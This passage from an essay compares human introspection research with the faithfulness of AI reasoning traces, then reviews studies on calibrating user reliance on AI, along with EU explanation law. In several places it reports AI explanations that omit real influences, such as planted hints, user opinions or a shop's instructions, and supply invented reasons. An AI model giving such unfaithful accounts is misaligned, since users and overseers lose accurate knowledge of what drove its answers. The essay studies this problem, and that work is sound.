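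For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how likeable she was, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Mayne and colleagues' experiment with swapped explanations applies a similar standard to language models.

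Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of detection.

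Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, one person who had chosen a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Other explanations still fitted the original choice. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out that participants noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar result for jam and tea, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

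An explanation of the wrong face is like the arguments DeepSeek V3 wrote for R1's answers in Palod and colleagues' study, because neither was based on the process that led to the choice or answer.

Split-brain patients are a more extreme example. Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In a case that Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported in 1978, the left half of the patient's brain, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, while the right half saw a snowy scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This was a sensible reason, but the half of his brain that produced it had not seen the snowy scene.

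### How much do people know about their choices?

These studies are weaker evidence against introspection than their reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The job-application study compares average reports with average effects, so if attractiveness swayed some readers but not others, and each reported this correctly, the averages would not reveal that they were right. The face experiment shows that people can invent reasons for quick, unimportant choices when they are deliberately deceived, but not that they usually do.

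*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse a mental process with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the fabrics and liked the last pair best, without knowing why it seemed better. This defends her introspection but not her explanation, because someone who asks why she chose that pair wants to know what made the difference. An AI's reasoning trace can have the same defect if it accurately records a one-sided argument but omits a professor's opinion that prompted it.

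The strongest evidence in favour of introspection is more recent. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as size and traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's actual choices. Observers who saw all of a person's choices also estimated that person's weights, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

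| Average correlation with the fitted weights | Homes | Films |
|---|---|---|
| People who made the choices | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Observers who saw the choices | 0.63 | 0.32 |

By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this is evidence of self-awareness. It also surprised specialists, as 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlation was still 0.75 without them. Morris and colleagues also argue that earlier studies of such choices underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighed all the attributes. In their own study, only 40% of participants did so, and the others used shortcuts.

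People were less accurate about those shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported the overall method they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied greatly from person to person, and people's questionnaire answers about how well they understood themselves did not predict it. A listener therefore can't judge an explanation by how much insight the speaker claims.

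The stocking and housing results are compatible. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and later gave them a list of attributes to rate. The shoppers in the stocking study had no list that included position. People seem to report fairly accurately how they weighed the things they recognise as reasons, but to be poor at reporting other influences. The manager could be right about how much experience counted relative to references and still be wrong about the influence of gender.

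Language models can pass a similar test. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes training models on example decisions in which the attributes had randomly generated weights, then asking them how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The models could report the weights they had learned, which they could not have guessed from common sense because the weights were random. Further training made the reports more accurate, including reports of weights the models already had before the experiment.

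This partly supports parity between people and models, but a weight describes a general tendency, and neither experiment tested whether a person or a model could say what decided a particular case. More accurate reports also do not prove better access to the process being reported. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out that people may report a mental process more accurately because they have become better at making inferences about it.

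### Reasons that do another job

A defender of parity could reply that reporting causes was never the main purpose of giving reasons. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade others and evaluating the arguments others produce. They later emphasised that people also use reasons to justify themselves. On this view, people naturally argue for their own side, and listeners catch errors because they are more demanding than speakers. A reason then invites listeners to check a decision, and a causally ungrounded AI explanation could do this as well as a human one.

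This works less well when the listener knows little about the subject and hears only one side, as chatbot users often do. It also gives no reason to believe either speaker's account of what influenced them.

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, suggests another benefit. Instinct, habit and social norms often lead people to good actions without any reasoning, and Cushman proposes that *rationalisation* evolved because it lets people learn from those actions. To rationalise is to invent, after acting, beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. People often go on to adopt these beliefs and desires. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into believing that they had subliminally chosen Greece over Thailand for a holiday, and those people began to like Greece more.

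In Cushman's example, an infant backs away from a ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights, and then concludes that heights are dangerous. The conclusion is true, although it was not why the infant moved. Cushman calls rationalisation a "useful fiction" but concedes that it doesn't always help.

An AI's explanation might be useful in the same way, by putting into words something sound that the model learned in training. But Cushman's argument depends on the action having a good source. If a chatbot recommended something because of a planted hint or a shop's instructions, its invented reasons would make a bad influence look like good advice. Even a useful fiction is a false account of what happened, so Cushman's theory supports learning from the stated reason but not believing that it caused the action.

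People who adopt their own rationalisations may also become more predictable. Someone who says she chose her flat for its light may look for light next time, whatever attracted her to the first one. A chatbot's explanation can influence its later answers in the same conversation, but it does not retrain the model, so a new conversation starts without the explanation unless the product carries it over.

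### What people have that AI systems lack

Human explanations benefit from a shared psychology. The outsiders who guessed what affects ratings of intelligence were almost perfectly accurate without seeing the application, because their theories about people were right in that case. Explanations based on such theories will often be right too, even if the speaker did not observe the cause. Theories about people are less dependable when applied to models, as the reply about carrying showed. Developers can't give a model a human mind, but they can partly make up for this by training models to report influences that researchers have measured, as Hase and Potts did with planted hints.

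People also have to answer for what they say. If the manager later hires a man with two years of experience, the rejected applicant can point out the inconsistency, and a court may demand an explanation. A chatbot can't be held to account in this way, but its operator could be. Companies could keep records of the reasons their systems give, let people challenge them, and pay compensation when a reason turns out to be false.

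However, accountability discourages lies better than it corrects sincere mistakes. A shopper facing a fine for false explanations would still mention the knit, because she believes it was her reason. To correct her, someone would have to know that position had swayed her, but Nisbett and Wilson could detect that effect only across a group, not in individual shoppers. Asking her to choose again with the order reversed would not show whether position had swayed her, because she would remember her first choice.

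AI has an advantage here in principle, because a company can rerun its hiring tool with only the applicant's gender changed, and no run will be affected by memories of the others. A company held accountable for its system's explanations could use such tests to find errors that a sincere manager could not find by introspection.

Long experience with a person is harder to replace. Over several years, colleagues may learn that the manager's stated reasons are reliable when they concern qualifications but not when they concern personality. A chatbot's users could learn something similar, but an update might change the model without changing how its explanations sound.

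### Does parity raise trust or lower it?

To be consistent, we must judge people and AI systems by the same standard, but we need not trust them equally. Human explanations and reasoning traces both reflect some influences well and others badly, but evidence about one does not transfer to the other. For example, shoppers' failure to notice that the position of stockings affected their choice is no reason to believe a chatbot about what influenced its answer.

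Parity between human and AI explanations therefore gives little reason to trust the AI ones more. But it does undermine the assumption that a person would necessarily explain the decision more accurately than an AI system. If neither the manager nor the tool can report the influence of gender, the employer won't learn about that influence by choosing the manager.

Parity also lowers trust in some human explanations, but many institutions were already cautious about them. Orchestras have auditioned musicians behind screens instead of asking the judges afterwards whether appearance had swayed them. Many medical trials conceal which patients received the drug, even from the doctors assessing those patients. Institutions use these precautions where a sincere explanation isn't enough, which counts against the objection's second claim. To find out whether her gender mattered, the rejected applicant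 would need to know how the manager or the tool, whichever made the decision, had treated men with three years of experience.

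## What helps users match their trust to what the system deserves?

Besides improving explanations, the makers of AI products can change what appears beside an answer, change what users have to do before accepting it, or tell users more about the system. Much of the useful evidence concerns fairly small changes, such as adding links to sources.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI that was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answer appeared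 alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Discrimination starts out negative because Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones, as one would expect from questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was apparently not significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and that difference was significant.

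Products may still do better to show explanations with sources than sources alone. If acceptance rates stayed as they are in the table, sources alone would lead to more correct final answers only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would end up correct in about 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) also never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Most people who clicked still got the question wrong, even though the links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the answer alone). So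 links helped people reject wrong answers but didn't make them suitably unsure of the answers they gave.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that over two thirds of South Americans live there, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is weaker evidence than the result for sources, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. But if the contradictions did cause the difference, they eliminated the explanations' persuasive effect, since people accepted about 73% of wrong answers without any explanation.

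Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would help only with errors that show up as contradictions in the text.

### Citations the model did not use

Theta's explanations were post-hoc rather than causally grounded. The researchers told ChatGPT which answer was correct, sometimes falsely, and asked it to explain why. ChatGPT supplied no links, so they put the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and attached three of its sources, chosen at random. The links had played no part in producing the text, but they still helped because readers could compare the answer with the linked pages.

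Readers can easily assume that a system got a claim from the source it cites, when the citation may only be a place to check the claim. In a preliminary study of 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, one participant who knew a lot about language models took a citation to imply "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Nine of the 16 thought ChatGPT's responses were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, often because of citations or step-by-step working.

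Suppose a chatbot produces a drug dose from its training and then attaches a link to a clinical guideline. A user who opens the link has good reason to believe the answer if the guideline gives the same dose, and can catch the mistake if the guideline has changed. But a user who only sees the link will probably assume the dose came from the current guideline. Several links can also mislead, because a system that searches for support after producing an answer may leave out pages that contradict it.

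Developers could test whether a citation is causally grounded much as researchers test hints, by removing the cited page from the model's input and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the page was not necessary, although the model may still have used it. More basically, users also need to know whether the page supports the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues that found that popular AI search engines frequently made statements their sources did not support.

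### Why lower trust may not change behaviour

If links are too coarse, a product could match each claim to the passage that supports it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this for questions about scientific papers. It splits an answer into claims, matches them to claims in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant ones that the answer left out. They compared it with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source text.

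With each interface, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited a draft that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than without it (4.22), a moderate difference (d = 0.44 standard deviations). But they didn't edit the drafts more. On a scale where 1 means leaving the draft untouched, average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, and the difference was not significant.

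With 26 people, the study could have missed a modest change in editing. Its measure also doesn't account for whether a passage needed editing, so someone who correctly left a good passage alone scored as relying on the model. Because the researchers didn't compare trust in accurate and inaccurate passages, it's unclear whether the fall in trust was justified.

Still, there is a good reason why people might trust a system less and go on using it in the same way. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the benefits of checking an AI's answer against the effort. One simple way to write this down is that checking pays when

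$$(1-p)\,d\,B > k$$

where $p$ is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be right, $d$ is the chance that a check would catch and fix an error, $B$ is what fixing it is worth, and $k$ is the effort of checking.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches every error, and fixing an error saves 30 minutes of later work. Someone who is 90% confident in the answer would expect checking to save 3 minutes of later work on average. If their confidence drops to 80%, they would expect it to save 6 minutes, which still isn't enough to justify a 10-minute check.

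The NASA participants were in a similar position. They were asked to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer each new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". They also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface, so it may have lowered $p$ without lowering $k$.

### Making checks cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

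In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted. Replacing the highlights with written directions ("left, up, right") removed the benefit because they took much more effort to follow. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

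People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, catching and correcting every error earns a person an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Careless acceptance is therefore partly a response to incentives, and many online experiments give people little reason to be careful.

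The simulated AI had no reasoning process, so the highlighted routes couldn't show how it reached its answers. The routes worked because every wrong one contained an error that people could see. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong answer often has no visible error, and making such an explanation easier to read won't help much. In the formula, $k$ falls but $d$ stays close to zero.

This account predicts that effortful explanations increase inappropriate reliance. Fernandes and colleagues, who describe their logic experiment as a direct test of the account, take it to predict a reduction. Their effortful explanations were full reasoning traces, and the group that saw them scored poorly, which fits the account rather well. The support is weak, though, because that group also used a different model.

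### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a product so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions on a task in which people looked at a photo of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to choose for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis covered 199 people.

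The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In those cases, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the forcing groups. The three forcing groups didn't differ significantly, so the study can't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, however. People identified the right ingredient in 57% of meals with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done a little worse when it was right, and the published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people more independent of the AI, which is useful when wrong advice does serious harm but less so when the AI is usually right.

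Stated trust did not differ significantly between the forcing groups and the others. PaperTrail had the opposite result, with lower trust but unchanged behaviour. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to test whether a remedy works.

Buçinca and colleagues worry that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, only this group improved significantly on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% correct among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. So the evidence that forcing widens the gap between the two groups is mixed.

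Many AI products now offer transparency by showing users a plan of the steps they propose to take, but users can approve it without much thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make them think harder. In writing tasks, 214 people reviewed such plans and the drafts that went with them. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

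Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining the two exercises was no improvement and may have been worse. Yet users considered the question about changing a step more helpful. Similarly, people in Shymanski and colleagues' pension experiment were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. A company that chose between remedies by surveying its users could easily pick the wrong one.

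The result for assumptions makes sense given how ungrounded explanations fail. Readers who check an argument's logic will notice contradictions, but they are more likely to notice an omission if they ask what the argument takes for granted. They still can't tell from the text whether the missing factor influenced the answer.

### Labels and published tests

A label could tell users that a reasoning summary may not reflect how the model reached its answer. This would address the mistake of assuming that coherent text describes a real process. Three participants in the think-aloud study, all knowledgeable about language models, already firmly rejected the idea that ChatGPT's explanations describe how it arrives at its answers.

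Martin-Boyle and colleagues mention earlier research in which simple, persistent disclaimers effectively influenced reliance. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a label about the model's process would work. To test this, a trial should show people the same answers and summaries with and without the label, then measure what they believe about the process and which answers they accept. The label might well correct their beliefs without affecting their reliance on the answers, since it doesn't make anything easier to check. It would also appear on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, so it couldn't help anyone tell them apart.

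Published faithfulness tests could be more specific. A company might report that when a user's stated opinion changed the answer, the summary mentioned that opinion 40% of the time. To be useful, the figure would have to cover the text users see, not just the raw trace. The company would also need to report the rate of false alarms and state its scoring rule clearly, because the choice of rule changed Young's results so much. Few individual users would read this, but a hospital or an employer choosing between products might, and could then decide which questions the explanations are good enough to answer.

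### Does the law require a true explanation?

European law helps to some extent. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems help make decisions about them. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no test of faithfulness, but an invented reason would hardly explain the system's role.

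The EU's Court of Justice was more explicit in 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that under the EU's data protection law, the customer could ask for an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A plausible justification written afterwards would meet that requirement only if it was also true of the procedure. Handing over a complex formula that the person cannot understand is not enough either. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which someone with access to the system can test.

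These rights apply to consequential decisions about a person, so they don't entitle someone who asks a chatbot about a washing machine to know why it recommended one brand.

### What a user can do now

The best-supported advice is to check the content where possible. The maze experiments and the results with Theta's links both suggest that people reject more wrong answers when they can compare them with something outside the AI's argument. People who clicked on Theta's links spent about two minutes on a question instead of one. Checking everything is unrealistic, so it makes sense to open the source for the claim on which the answer depends.

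Asking a model for the case against its answer is less well supported by evidence. In Palod and colleagues' exam study, people accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, when they saw two-sided arguments than when they saw one-sided ones. The participants were also given these arguments and didn't have to ask for them. According to research that Kim and colleagues cite, models often change their answers when challenged, so a reversal doesn't prove that the original answer was wrong. An objection is more useful if it names something the user can check, such as a figure or a missing condition.

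Varying the question can reveal influences that the explanation omits. A user who has mentioned preferring option B can start a new conversation and ask again without stating the preference. If the answer repeatedly switches from B to A, the preference probably mattered, even if the explanation didn't mention it. Researchers have used this method successfully across thousands of questions, but a user who tries it only two or three times can easily mistake random variation for an influence. An answer that stays the same may also still be wrong.

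For the rest, users have to rely on the system's track record with similar questions. The case for this rests more on argument than on experiments with users. A personal record is also less precise than it feels. Ben, who found 38 of his tax chatbot's 40 answers correct, can be reasonably sure only that its accuracy on such questions is between about 83% and 99%. If the company updates the model, he will have to start checking again.
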